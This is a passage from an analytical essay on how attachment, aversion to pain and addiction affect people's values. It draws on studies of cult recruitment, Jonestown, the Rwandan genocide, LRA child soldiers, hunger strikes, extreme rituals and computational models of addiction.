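Galanter gave the guests psychological tests during their stay, so he did not have to rely on what converts remembered. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he reports that guests who went home after two days liked the group less and accepted less of its creed than those who stayed on. Those who stayed on but left without joining believed as much as those who joined and felt just as close to the group, but they had stronger personal ties outside it.

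This is some of the best evidence that attachment can hold someone back from a doctrine, because it compares people who had become equally convinced. But 9 percent of 104 is about nine people, and only about twenty others dropped out late. A difference between groups this small could easily be due to chance, or to something else people with many friends have in common, such as a job to go back to.

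### Relief from belonging

Recruits also stay because membership makes them feel better. In *The "relief effect"* (1978), Galanter proposed that human beings evolved to feel less anxiety and low mood when they are close to a group. He reported that neurotic symptoms had declined among people who joined a close-knit sect. *The "Moonies"* (1979), a survey of 237 Unification Church members, found that they remembered much more distress from before their conversion. If their memories were accurate, the church had helped them, but they still scored below people of the same age and sex on a scale of general well-being.

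Galanter then studied 305 members who were engaged to partners Moon had chosen for them. According to *"Moonies" get married*, 95 percent were still active in the church three years later, and 85 percent had married the assigned partner. But they scored below the general population on well-being, and members who had gone against the church's expectations were more distressed than the rest. Close ties to the church seemed to offset the strain of the marriages it had arranged, with members turning to one another for comfort.

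Relief of this kind could also keep people from leaving. In *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, 23 of 66 former members reported serious emotional problems after they left. These problems could have had other causes, since many had also lost their home and occupation.

All of these studies depended on the church's help. Langone, in *Research on Destructive Cults*, notes that every engaged member cooperated when Galanter collected his data at a meeting the church had organised. Another team had posted 100 questionnaires to members of such groups and received no replies. People who fill in a form while their leaders watch may report more relief than they feel. They are less likely to exaggerate their unhappiness, so the low well-being scores are easier to believe.

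Many parents thought their adult children had lost the power to choose, and some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them and hold them until they renounced the group. Barker found that these children often returned to the group more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. By using force to restore the relationship, the parents had damaged the one tie that might have drawn their children home.

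### Leaders who separate their members

Groups can also make use of attachment in ways other than warm friendship. Barker describes a woman she calls Amy, who came to an Eastern spiritual movement through yoga classes and went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. Amy had wanted to get away from an overbearing father and do some good in the world, and the movement ran schools for orphans.

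The group also cut Amy off from her family and former friends until she believed she had nowhere else to go. She had expected loving brothers and sisters, but when two members grew close, the leaders were likely to send them to different parts of the world. Barker argues that isolation made members easier to control because they could not compare their doubts with one another. Amy instead became attached to the guru, who almost certainly did not know she existed, and believed that he spoke to her in dreams.

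At a training centre in South America, Amy's trainer starved her of food and sleep and sexually abused her, on the pretext of teaching her detachment. "In the end, I just didn't feel," she told Barker. By then she had little of the feeling that the first of the four steps involves. What she did next was not the free choice of someone who had weighed her affections and preferred the cause. Barker met her later and got to know her over ten years, so the account relies on Amy's memory, but she had little to gain by inventing something so humiliating.

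### Jonestown

The People's Temple was an American church. Its racial integration and its care for the poor and the old attracted many of its members, most of whom were black. In 1977 its leader, Jim Jones, moved hundreds of them to Jonestown, a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. On 18 November 1978, gunmen from the Temple killed the visiting US congressman Leo Ryan and four other people at a nearby airstrip. Within hours, Jones and more than 900 of his followers were dead, nearly all of them from poison.

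People often call the Jonestown deaths a mass suicide, although the children did not choose to die. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, notes that nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and that the adults poisoned the babies first, then the older children. Another 200 were over 65, and some of them could hardly have run into the jungle.

The other adults were not free either. Jones's staff held their passports, and armed guards stood around the pavilion where they gathered. The community had rehearsed the ritual several times before, so some may at first have taken it for another test of loyalty. Of the dead at Jonestown itself, only Jones and one of his nurses had gunshot wounds, so Barker seems to be mistaken in saying that several people were shot as they tried to escape. A Guyanese pathologist reported injection marks on many of the bodies he examined, which suggests force. But American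 doctors performed only seven autopsies, on bodies that had already decayed, and nobody can say how many adults took the poison willingly.

A tape recording of the last meeting survives. One woman, Christine Miller, argued with Jones and said that the babies deserved to live. Other members shouted her down. Jones told the crowd that soldiers would come and torture their children. A parent who believed him had a reason, out of love, to want a quick death for the child. Once the children had died, their parents had lost the strongest attachment that might have made them resist, and much of what they had to live for.

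More than a dozen residents, including whole families, had asked to leave with Ryan earlier that day. They had lived under the same isolation and heard the same sermons as everyone else. Their departure seems to have helped convince Jones that the settlement was falling apart. It also shows that some residents still had loyalties outside the group, despite Jones's efforts, and acted on them as soon as an outsider offered to fly them out.

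### Neighbours and brothers in Rwanda

Most of the killers in the 1994 Rwandan genocide were farmers who lived at home and went out to kill in groups of men they already knew. In 2002 the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 of them in 15 Rwandan prisons. He sampled only convicts who had pleaded guilty, because those who denied their crimes could not explain why they had committed them.

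Most of the men Straus interviewed said they had got on well with their Tutsi neighbours before the war, and more than half had a Tutsi relative. When he asked why they had taken part in the genocide, the most common answer was pressure from other Hutu. Groups of men went from house to house collecting recruits, and a man who stayed at home could expect a fine, a beating or worse. The next most common answer was fear or anger about the war with the Tutsi-led rebels, especially after the president's death. Far fewer mentioned looting or hatred of Tutsi.

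Convicted killers have a motive to say that others made them do it, much as the men of Battalion 101 had a motive not to mention antisemitism. Pressure and willingness also mix easily, since a man who fears the group may be recruiting for it a few days later. But the prisoners had already confessed, and any who wanted only to excuse themselves could have blamed the government or the radio instead of their neighbours.

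Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the killing, equal to 14 to 17 percent of adult Hutu men, so about five in six did not take part. His estimate may be too low, since the prosecutions Yanagizawa-Drott counted would equal roughly 40 percent of the same population. But those prosecutions include women, teenagers and people falsely accused, so 40 percent is probably too high. Either way, a very large number of men lived through the same months without killing anyone, though some were never asked to.

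To find out what distinguished the men who took part in the violence, the political scientist Omar McDoom mapped the homes of 3,426 residents of one Rwandan community and marked who had joined in. The larger the share of violent people in a man's household or neighbourhood, the more likely he was to be violent himself. McDoom attributes this to social influence. A brother or neighbour can ask a man to come along, vouch for what the group is doing, and notice if he stays away.

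In a second study, he compared the social networks of participants and non-participants. The participants had more connections overall and more connections to other participants, and family and neighbourhood ties mattered most. They were not isolated people who had never learned to care about others. If anything, men with fewer friends had fewer people who might recruit them.

A map cannot prove that the violence spread from one relative to another. People in the same household are alike in many ways, men who lived near an organiser may each have received the same order, and witnesses at a trial may have accused whole families together. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that close ties generally keep people from cruelty.

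### Killing some people and saving others

Bonds with Tutsi restrained some killers, though often only towards a particular person or at a particular time. The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii interviewed people in two rural communities about the lowest-ranking participants, whom she called "joiners". She found that local ties and group dynamics explained their behaviour better than hatred or fear of Tutsi did. Joiners killed when they were in a group, but one who met a Tutsi alone sometimes helped that person or let them go.

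The men felt for the victim in both situations. When the others were watching, that feeling didn't outweigh their other motives, so the third of the four steps failed. The same men could act on it when they were alone. Similarly, Milgram's participants secretly gave weaker shocks when the experimenter was out of the room.

The sociologist Aliza Luft interviewed 31 Hutu and argues that "killer" and "rescuer" are poor labels for people, because some individuals moved between killing, refusing to kill and saving lives. She attributes these shifts to several causes, including bribes, personal relationships, pressure from the group and changes in how the men thought about killing. Some Hutu husbands joined attacks and killed Tutsi strangers partly out of attachment to their own Tutsi wives, hoping the other men would leave the women alone.

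A man who hid one Tutsi family and attacked another could still care about Tutsi, but he treated the family he hid as an exception, as the Germans did with their one "decent Jew". Interviewees like to remember the people they saved, so their accounts may make such rescues seem a larger part of their lives than they were.

### Children made to harm their families

The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that fought the Ugandan government from the late 1980s, got most of its fighters by abducting them. It took tens of thousands of young people, many adolescents. Its leader, Joseph Kony, claimed to receive instructions from spirits. The economist Christopher Blattman and the psychologist Jeannie Annan surveyed young men in northern Uganda, including several hundred whom the group had abducted. The group had severely beaten about two-thirds of these abductees, forced a fifth to kill someone,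 and forced nearly 10 percent to kill a relative or friend.

In *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (2013), the political scientist Bernd Beber and Blattman explain why commanders would do this to recruits they needed. A commander cannot watch everyone all the time, so he has to make running away look worse than staying. In a simplified form of their argument, a recruit stays if

S > (1 − p)H − pC

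where S is what he expects from staying, H is what he thinks life at home would be worth, p is his chance of getting caught, and C is how bad the punishment would be. A commander can raise S with food, rank or a sense of mission. He can raise p and C with guards and executions. He can also lower H by persuading the recruit that he has no home to return to.

An armed group can keep a boy from leaving by making him kill a relative, which takes less effort than guarding him. The killing gives him reason to believe that his family and village will never take him back, whether or not that is true. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) also told recruits that the army or their own neighbours would kill them if they returned. The method depends on the boy's attachment to his family, since a boy who did not care what his family thought would have less to lose.

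Beber and Blattman argue that because children are less able fighters than adults, they are worth recruiting only if they are easier to frighten, indoctrinate and deceive. Their survey suggested that this was true of the younger recruits. This explains why a commander might prefer a twelve-year-old to a man of 25, who has a clearer idea of the outside world and is more confident that he could find his way back to it.

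The group won over some of the children it had terrorised. A large minority of those it held for more than a few weeks told the researchers they had felt loyal to Kony at some point. They had depended on the group for food and protection, often for years, and some had risen to command others. But most of the abductees who returned had escaped, many fairly soon. Obedience at gunpoint is also weak evidence of a change in values. The survey could not reach recruits who had died or were still in the bush, and the most loyal may have been among them. Feeling loyal does not make a child responsible for what adults forced him to do.

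### Whether attachment failed

The soldier's love for his mother did not keep him out of the Unification Church, and good relations with Tutsi neighbours did not keep Straus's prisoners from killing. These cases could mean that attachment does little to hold values in place, or that it worked as strongly as ever but bound people to a group that wanted the wrong things. The second reading fits a man who kills because he cannot bear to let his brothers down, since he is acting out of attachment.

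If the second reading is right, a change in whom a person can see or hear should change what he does. The student's wife, the late dropouts in Galanter's workshops and Fujii's joiners alone on a path all fit this. A study of radio broadcasts aimed at the LRA in its later years, after it had left Uganda for neighbouring countries, fits too. Local stations put returned fighters and relatives on air to tell those still in the bush that it was safe to come home. The economists Alexander Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes compared places with better and worse reception, as Yanagizawa-Drott had done for Rwanda. Where more of these messages got through, more fighters defected and fewer people died. The broadcasts also carried practical information about amnesty, so affection cannot explain the whole effect.

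The first reading still fits some of the evidence better. Many Rwandan killers saw their Tutsi neighbours every day, so their bonds with them were active without any reminder from the radio. They also had active bonds with men who could punish them, and these usually had more influence on what they did. Fear partly explains this, but we can't separate its effect from that of loyalty using the interviews.

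On either reading, attachment is an unreliable way to preserve values, because it ties a person to other people and not to any principle. A man who is kind because his family is kind has a strong reason to stay kind while he lives among them. If he moves in with people who despise kindness, and comes to love them, the same disposition pushes him away from kindness. A leader who understands this will first change whom a recruit spends time with, and try to persuade him later.

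Control over people's bonds also has limits. The Unification Church had charge of its members' children from birth, and for many of them parents, friends and faith all gave them reasons to stay. Barker found that a large majority of the first group to grow up in the church have since left it.

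## Pain and the fear of death set aside for a cause

Some people starve for a belief, and others pay to have skewers put through their cheeks. This is surprising because people's aversion to their own pain and death should be harder to redirect than their attachments. Someone who joins a commune can come to love new friends, but a burn will hurt as much as it did before. The aversion should also make it hard to live by a doctrine that demands suffering, because someone who has to starve for a belief has a strong reason to ask whether it is true.

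Any of the first three steps could fail in such people. A believer may feel less pain than other people would. He may feel all of it but take it as an offering or a test rather than a reason to stop. Or he may badly want the pain to end but want something else more. His aversion to pain has weakened only in the first case.

### Shocks in front of the Virgin Mary

In *An fMRI study measuring analgesia enhanced by religion as a belief system*, Wiech, Farias and colleagues (2008) tested whether belief can reduce pain. They gave electric shocks to 12 Catholics and 12 atheists and agnostics in Oxford. The Catholics went to mass at least once a week and prayed every day. Each participant lay in a scanner and looked at a portrait for 30 seconds, then kept looking at it during 20 shocks to the back of the hand. The portrait was sometimes a praying Virgin Mary and sometimes Leonardo da Vinci's *Lady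 with an Ermine*, with the ermine removed. The researchers set the current for each person at a level that person had rated 80 out of 100.

The Catholics rated the shocks as less painful when they looked at the Virgin (p = 0.02). The non-believers preferred the Leonardo, but it did not reduce their pain, so liking a picture does not seem to be enough. The Catholics also showed more activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which other studies have linked to reinterpreting unpleasant experiences. They said the Virgin had made them feel calm, safe or cared for. Wiech and colleagues think the image helped them detach from the pain, though they could not rule out simple distraction.

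Some of the Catholics may also have guessed the experiment's purpose and felt that they ought to suffer less in front of the Virgin. The more positively the image affected them, the less pain they reported. The correlation of −0.93 is remarkably high for a dozen people, and giving the two ratings one after the other may have encouraged them to be consistent.

*Reduced Pain Sensation and Reduced BOLD Signal in Parietofrontal Networks* (Elmholdt, Skewes and colleagues, 2017) reports a later experiment in which 28 devout Protestants prayed during painful shocks. According to *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a systematic review, religious prayer made the pain 11 percent less intense and 26 percent less unpleasant than secular prayer did. The review also describes a comparable experiment on mindfulness meditation, where the reductions were 40 and 57 percent, so such relief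 does not depend on religious belief. An 11 percent reduction in the pain of a shock to the hand is too small an effect to enable anyone to endure execution by fire.

### Skewers and charity in Mauritius

Every year many Tamil Hindus perform the kavadi, a pilgrimage in honour of the god Murugan. Men pierce themselves with needles and hooks and push metal rods through both cheeks. They then walk for several hours and climb a steep hill to the temple, carrying portable altars that can weigh 60 kilograms. Some also drag chariots by hooks in their skin.

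The anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas and his colleagues studied the festival in Mauritius in *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013). The study involved 86 people, according to Aarhus University's *IMC Researchers Published in Psychological Science*. The researchers paid participants 200 rupees, about two days' wages for an unskilled worker, to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to charity. UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals* reports that the men who performed the painful ritual, and the friends and relatives who watched them, gave over twice as much as people who took part in a milder one. Xygalatas's co-author Joseph Bulbulia says "almost twice" in *Pain makes people more charitable* (2013). In both accounts, people who described more pain gave more.

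The men clearly felt the pain, but if it is an offering to the god, more pain makes the offering larger and gives them no reason to stop. Their relatives, who had no hooks in their backs, were generous too, so the emotion of the day may explain much of the giving. The men had also chosen which ritual to perform, and the more devout may be more charitable anyway.

Laboratory experiments avoid this last problem. *The Martyrdom Effect* describes five experiments, including one with real money and real pain, in which people gave more to a cause when they expected giving to involve pain or effort. But when people could choose between a painful fundraising event and an easy one, most preferred the easy one. They still disliked pain, but it made their contribution seem worth more to them.

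Enduring the kavadi may also make people feel better afterwards. In *Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being*, Xygalatas, Khan and colleagues compared 19 men who performed it with 20 from the same community who did not. Participants wore monitoring armbands before, during and after the festival. Three weeks later, the researchers found no lasting physical harm. The performers rated their own health about half a point higher than before on a five-point scale, a significantly bigger improvement than the other group's. Their depression and anxiety, which were low to begin with, did not change noticeably.

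Men with many piercings reported more improvement than men with one or two, but only four men had many piercings. Poorer men, and perhaps those with a chronic illness, were more likely to choose the most painful version of the kavadi. Devotees often perform the ritual to fulfil a vow to the god in return for a favour such as healing, so a sick man may see the pain as part of a bargain. If he expects to get better, he may also rate his health more highly afterwards, whether or not it has improved.

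Belief can also influence how much pain people expect. Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, asked 369 Tamils and Christians to estimate the toll and benefits of the kavadi ritual. The Tamils estimated a lower physical toll and greater benefits than the Christians did. A devotee may therefore find the pain meaningful and also expect less of it than an outsider would.

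### Sacred values and identity fusion

People may suffer for a cause even when the suffering has no value in itself. Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it for any material gain. Sacred values may be religious, such as obedience to God's law, or secular, such as national independence. Researchers usually test for them by offering something in exchange. In one study, participants could earn money by anonymously writing "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper, which they then burned.

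Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, argues that people are most willing to make sacrifices when they hold a sacred value and also feel that they and their group are one, which psychologists call identity fusion. He calls people with both "devoted actors". To measure fusion, researchers show people pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees, with a small circle marked "Me" and a larger one for the group. People count as fused if they choose the pair in which the group's circle completely contains their own.

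| Where | Sacred value | Devoted actors |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment | Strict Islamic law | About a third |
| Gaza, after 15 months of war | Strict Islamic law | About a fifth |
| Spain, after a reminder of terrorist threats | Democracy | 12% |
| Taiwan, reservists and others likely to respond to an invasion | Democracy | 49% |

Atran's colleagues also interviewed fighters in Iraq, including members of ISIS and of the PKK, a secular Kurdish movement. The most committed said they would sacrifice their families for their sacred values and reject comrades who gave those values up. If so, their commitment to the cause was also stronger than attachment, which held many Rwandans to their group.

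Critics have called such values "pseudo-sacred", because people who say they would never trade a value sometimes do when, for example, it would save many lives. Atran replies that people have died for theirs in wars. Some fighters have, but most of the evidence about sacred values and fusion comes from asking people what they would be willing to do. A reservist in Taipei can say he would die for democracy without risking anything, and many people who say such things probably overestimate their courage.

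### Supporters of militant groups in the scanner

Atran and colleagues have also scanned the brains of people who say they would die for a cause. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, began with 146 men from Barcelona's Pakistani community and scanned 30 who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. The men rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Their ratings averaged 6.61 for their sacred values and 3.8 for the others, and they answered faster when the value was sacred.

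They also showed less activity in several brain regions that other studies have linked to weighing costs and benefits. Hamid and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the men relied less on such calculation when a sacred value was at stake. If so, "outweighed" may be the wrong word, since the men may not have been weighing pain and death against the cause. But the same regions are active in many kinds of mental effort, so the men may just have found the sacred questions easier. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes another scanning study of Pakistani militant sympathisers, in which activity in a region that tracks how much people value something rose with their willingness to fight and die. That fits the ordinary idea that a strong motive overrides a weaker one.

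In a second experiment, Hamid's team showed the men made-up figures, which they presented as the average answers of Barcelona's Pakistani community. On some questions, they set the figure two points lower than the man's own answer. Many of the men were outraged, but when they rated the same values again, they were less willing to fight and die for them. This was as true of sacred values as of others. Yet when the researchers reached 18 of the men six months later, almost all the values that had been sacred still were.

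Rejection by outsiders can make people more willing to fight and die for a cause. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, scanned 38 young Moroccan men in Barcelona who had expressed willingness to support or take part in jihadist violence. Before the scan, each man played a two-minute computer game of catch with three players he believed were young Spaniards. Half the men got the ball only twice in 30 throws. These men became more willing to fight and die for values they did not hold sacred, but their ratings for sacred values did not show this effect.

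The brain results of the two studies are hard to reconcile. Sacred values were associated with less activity in the inferior frontal gyrus among the Pakistani men, but with more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus among the Moroccans. Pretus and colleagues link this region to retrieving moral rules, while the later study links it to calculation. The ratings are better evidence than the scans, although they record only what the men said.

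### Hunger strikes

A hunger striker actually suffers for his cause rather than just saying he would, and he has weeks to reconsider, unlike a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. In 1981 Irish republican prisoners at the Maze prison in Northern Ireland refused food because the British government would not treat them as political prisoners. They kept refusing even though warders kept putting meals in their cells. Bobby Sands, the first to begin, died after 66 days, and nine more men died that summer.

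Hunger usually fades after the first few days of a fast, but weakness, nausea and failing eyesight follow, so the men continued to suffer. They also still cared about what they were giving up. On the first day, Sands wrote in his diary that he knew he had broken his mother's heart. The men wanted concessions from the government and would have preferred to live.

Twenty-three men took part in the strike. Of the 13 who survived, two stopped because of medical complications. Four lost consciousness, and their relatives then authorised doctors to treat them. A fifth gave up after his family said it would do the same. The remaining six were still fasting in October, when the prisoners ended the strike because more families were likely to step in. Judging by this record, their families' love for them, mostly that of mothers and wives, seems to have done more to end the men's fasts than hunger did.

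The prisoners' leaders had chosen the hunger strikers from a larger group of volunteers, so the strikers were probably unusually determined. After the first deaths, a man who began to eat would also have felt that he was betraying his dead friends. He could reverse his decision each morning, but doing so became harder as the strike continued. None of this suggests that the men's values had changed. Most had been committed republicans for years, and they overrode their aversion to suffering to keep acting as republicans.

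### Whether suicide attackers already wanted to die

The criminologist Adam Lankford disputes in *The Myth of Martyrdom* (2013) that suicide attackers valued their cause more than their lives, though they seem to be the clearest examples of people who did. He argues that many were suicidal in the ordinary sense, because of depression, grief, shame or illness, and that an attack gave them a way to die that their community would honour. He listed more than 130 attackers with risk factors for suicide. Islam forbids suicide, so a devout Muslim who wanted to die had a strong reason to call his death martyrdom. Other attackers were coerced, as were many of the people who died at Jonestown.

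The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari provided some of the best evidence for this view. He and his colleagues compared 15 Palestinians who had tried to carry out suicide attacks and failed with other imprisoned militants and with organisers of such attacks. Six of the 15 showed suicidal tendencies, but none of the men in the comparison groups did.

Lankford's critics object that he lists cases without giving the totals needed to judge them. Thousands of people have carried out suicide attacks, and many people in war zones have lost a relative or a job. The sociologists Robert Brym and Bader Araj interviewed families and friends of about forty Palestinian bombers and found little sign that the bombers had been suicidal. They also questioned how much psychologists can learn about successful bombers by testing men in prison who failed or were caught. Lankford reasonably replies to the interviews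 that a family proud of its martyr will not want to describe him as depressed. Merari compared the men he tested with other prisoners, so prison alone cannot explain his result either.

Merari's figure of 40 percent comes from only 15 people, so the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about one in six to two in three. It seems likely that some attackers, but not most, wanted to die before they took up a cause. The scanning studies cannot settle this, because both teams screened participants for psychiatric disorders.

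If a man already wanted to die, his fear of death was weak before any recruiter met him, so his attack provides little evidence about whether a doctrine can overcome that fear. Recruiters may also look for such men. But Lankford's argument is harder to apply to hunger strikers who hoped for a settlement. Suicide bombings are also poor evidence about pain, because the explosion kills the bomber almost at once.

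### What happened to the aversion

Few of these people had lost their aversion to pain. Prayer and religious images reduce pain somewhat, but the believers in the experiments still found the shocks painful. For the kavadi performers, the pain mostly took on a different meaning, while the hunger strikers had a motive stronger than their aversion. Both can happen in the same person. When a prisoner sees his hunger as a sacrifice for his comrades, that meaning may make it easier for his motive to outweigh the hunger.

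Aversion to pain is a poor safeguard for a person's values because it can make him betray them. An interrogator who tortures a prisoner for the names of his friends is counting on that aversion to overcome his loyalty. If the prisoner holds out, his values have not drifted. Atran notes that fusion and sacred values can serve peace and tolerance as well as war, and gives Gandhi and Martin Luther King as peaceful examples. But a prisoner loyal to a group that bombs markets may also hold out, without the pain making him reconsider the bombing.

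## Addiction: when the reward system itself is altered

The hunger strikers at the Maze and the kavadi performers in Mauritius still disliked pain, and put up with it for a cause or a god. An addictive drug can change what people do without any cause or doctrine, because it acts directly on the brain systems that make things attractive. These systems are supposed to help keep values steady. A man goes on caring for his children, friends and work partly because they are rewarding. If a drug comes to attract him far more than any of them, the same systems draw him away from the people and work he values.

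When a man steals from his mother to buy heroin, the theft does not show whether his values have changed. He may no longer care about her, or he may care as much as ever and hate what he is doing.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

For much of the twentieth century, researchers thought that people started taking drugs for pleasure and continued to avoid withdrawal. This view does not explain why people become addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal symptoms, or why they relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, the psychologists Robinson and Berridge (2024) reviewed the evidence for an alternative they proposed in 1993.

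They distinguish the pleasure of a reward, which they call "liking", from its motivational pull, which they call "wanting" or incentive salience. Anything associated with the reward can have this pull too, such as a syringe or a street corner. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it is more primitive than a considered wish, and a person may not be conscious of it. Their theory combines three claims:

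1. Repeated drug use makes the mesolimbic dopamine system, a pathway that runs from the midbrain and releases the chemical messenger dopamine, more reactive in vulnerable people. Researchers call this sensitisation.
2. Sensitisation lasts for months or years after the person stops taking the drug.
3. Dopamine in this system produces "wanting" but not "liking".

If all three are true, a vulnerable person will want the drug more and more, especially when something reminds him of it, even if he enjoys it no more than before.

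The claim about dopamine was surprising because most scientists in the 1980s thought dopamine produced pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never voluntarily ate or drank again, but when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats still licked their lips.

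Human studies support the same conclusion. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, but patients who have become apathetic about food still give chocolate and milkshakes normal ratings for pleasantness. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who became addicted wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

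Researchers have made rats "want" something painful. A rat normally avoids an electrified rod after one or two shocks. But when researchers used light to stimulate a rat's amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, each time it met the rod, the rat kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The shocks apparently still hurt. Pairing the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine could make a rat pursue only that one and ignore the other. No drug affects people this precisely, but the experiment shows that an animal can still find pain unpleasant while losing the motivation to avoid it.

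Not everyone who takes drugs becomes sensitised. Robinson and Berridge note that between 25 and 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4 percent of people who receive opioids for pain later use them problematically. They also say that a sensitised brain may respond strongly to drugs only in places the person associates with taking them. For example, flight attendants who smoke tend not to crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over. This dependence on place is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since supporters can attribute a negative result to the unfamiliar laboratory.

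### Distress, habit and weak control

Opponent-process theory explains addiction mainly by withdrawal. It holds that the pleasure of a drug triggers an unpleasant reaction, which brings the person back to a normal state and grows stronger with repeated use. Eventually he takes the drug to stop feeling bad. The neuroscientist George Koob has argued that stress chemicals in the brain produce this reaction. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve distress, but say that people also relapse when they feel fine. If Koob is right about a particular addict, a normal aversion to suffering drives him back to the drug.

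Other researchers think drug-taking becomes a habit that familiar situations trigger automatically. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that he was smoking at the time. Habit explains lapses like this, but not the ingenuity an addict may need to find money and a new dealer every day. Where addiction is only a habit, it is little evidence of what a person values, because people do many things by habit without caring about them.

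A third group of researchers emphasises damage to self-control. Heavy drug use can impair the frontal parts of the brain that people use to weigh consequences, and some people had poor self-control before they took any drugs. Robinson and Berridge agree that this matters, but they think the main problem is the strength of the urge to take the drug.

### The dispute over opioids

Most of the original evidence for sensitisation came from stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine. The neuroscientist Aldo Badiani and his colleagues think heroin works differently. Both rats and human users prefer to take heroin at home, but cocaine in more stimulating places. The psychiatrist David Nutt and his colleagues cite a scanning study in which 50 milligrams of heroin made addicted people euphoric without any detectable release of dopamine in the striatum, the part of the brain where the dopamine pathway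 mostly ends.

Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it can. They point out that the people in the negative studies had used heroin for about ten years and had taken methadone only a day before the scan. In animals, tolerance and withdrawal can hide sensitisation for days or weeks after the last dose. The scans are also insensitive. In one study, morphine changed the signal by 8 to 9 percent in healthy people who had used opioids but were not dependent on them. Critics called this change very small, but other research suggests that dopamine has to rise about fivefold to change the signal by 10 percent.

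The scans are insensitive, which weakens the negative results but is not evidence for the theory. Robinson and Berridge admit that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory. They found two studies in which an opioid raised dopamine in people, and neither used heroin. Many other studies show that pictures of heroin and similar cues produce craving and activity in regions linked to motivation, but these scans measure blood flow and cannot show that dopamine is the cause. In the morphine study, people with a larger dopamine response reported less of a high. Critics treated this as a problem for the theory, but it is consistent with the view that dopamine does not produce pleasure.

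### Redish's learning model

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that a drug could keep increasing its own appeal without sensitisation. He began with how animals learn about ordinary rewards. When a monkey gets unexpected juice, its dopamine cells fire. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, they fire at the light but no longer at the juice. Many neuroscientists therefore think that dopamine carries a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

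In the simplest version of the model, V is how much reward the animal expects from an action, R is the reward it gets, and the error is

error = R − V

After each reward, the animal adds a fraction of the error to V. This fraction is the learning rate. If R is 1, V starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first error is 1 and V rises to 0.1. The next error is 0.9, so V rises by only 0.09. As V approaches 1, the error approaches 0 and learning stops.

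Redish assumed that a drug also causes a surge of dopamine that no amount of learning can cancel. He called this surge D, and changed the error to

error = the larger of (R − V + D) and D

The error can therefore never be less than D. If D is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, each use adds at least 0.05 to V, and 100 uses add at least 5. Suppose that the drug also gives an ordinary reward of 1:

| Number of uses | V for an ordinary reward of 1 | V for a drug with the same reward and D = 0.5 |
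|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.48 |

After ten uses, the drug's value is only modestly higher than that of the ordinary reward, but after 100 it is more than five times as high. It keeps growing because the error cannot fall below D. If D were simply added to the reward, V would level off at 1.5, as it would for a somewhat better meal.

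Redish called it "highly unlikely" that V really grows forever, because the brain adapts to drugs. When he made each dose 1 percent less effective than the one before, V stayed finite and his simulations gave similar results. His simulated users still cut back as the drug became more expensive, though by less than they did for ordinary rewards, and they were more likely to turn the drug down when the alternative was large.

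V is only a prediction that guides action, so a high V does not mean that the person would defend his drug use on reflection. Redish's model shows how a brain that normally corrects its overestimates could fail to correct its overestimate of a drug. Someone who overestimates how much he will enjoy a restaurant is disappointed and stops going. In the model, a drug user's brain registers every dose as better than expected, so he never gets the disappointment signal that would lower V.

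### Experiments that counted against the model

Researchers could test Redish's model using an effect psychologists call blocking. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then comes on together with the tone, the rat learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. With a drug in place of food, the error in Redish's model never reaches zero, so the rat should learn about the light as well.

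Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking occurred after all. In 2010 Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for the same dose of cocaine, then removed one lever and made the other deliver smaller doses. The model predicted that the remaining lever would still become more valuable with every dose, but the rats' behaviour did not fit that prediction. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, acknowledged both results but suggested that the model might apply only to the minority of animals that become addicted.

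He cited an experiment with nicotine as support. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, trained 134 rats with either food or nicotine. They then gave the rats two levers, one that turned on the second cue and one that did nothing. A rat that had learned nothing about the cue would press the two levers equally often.

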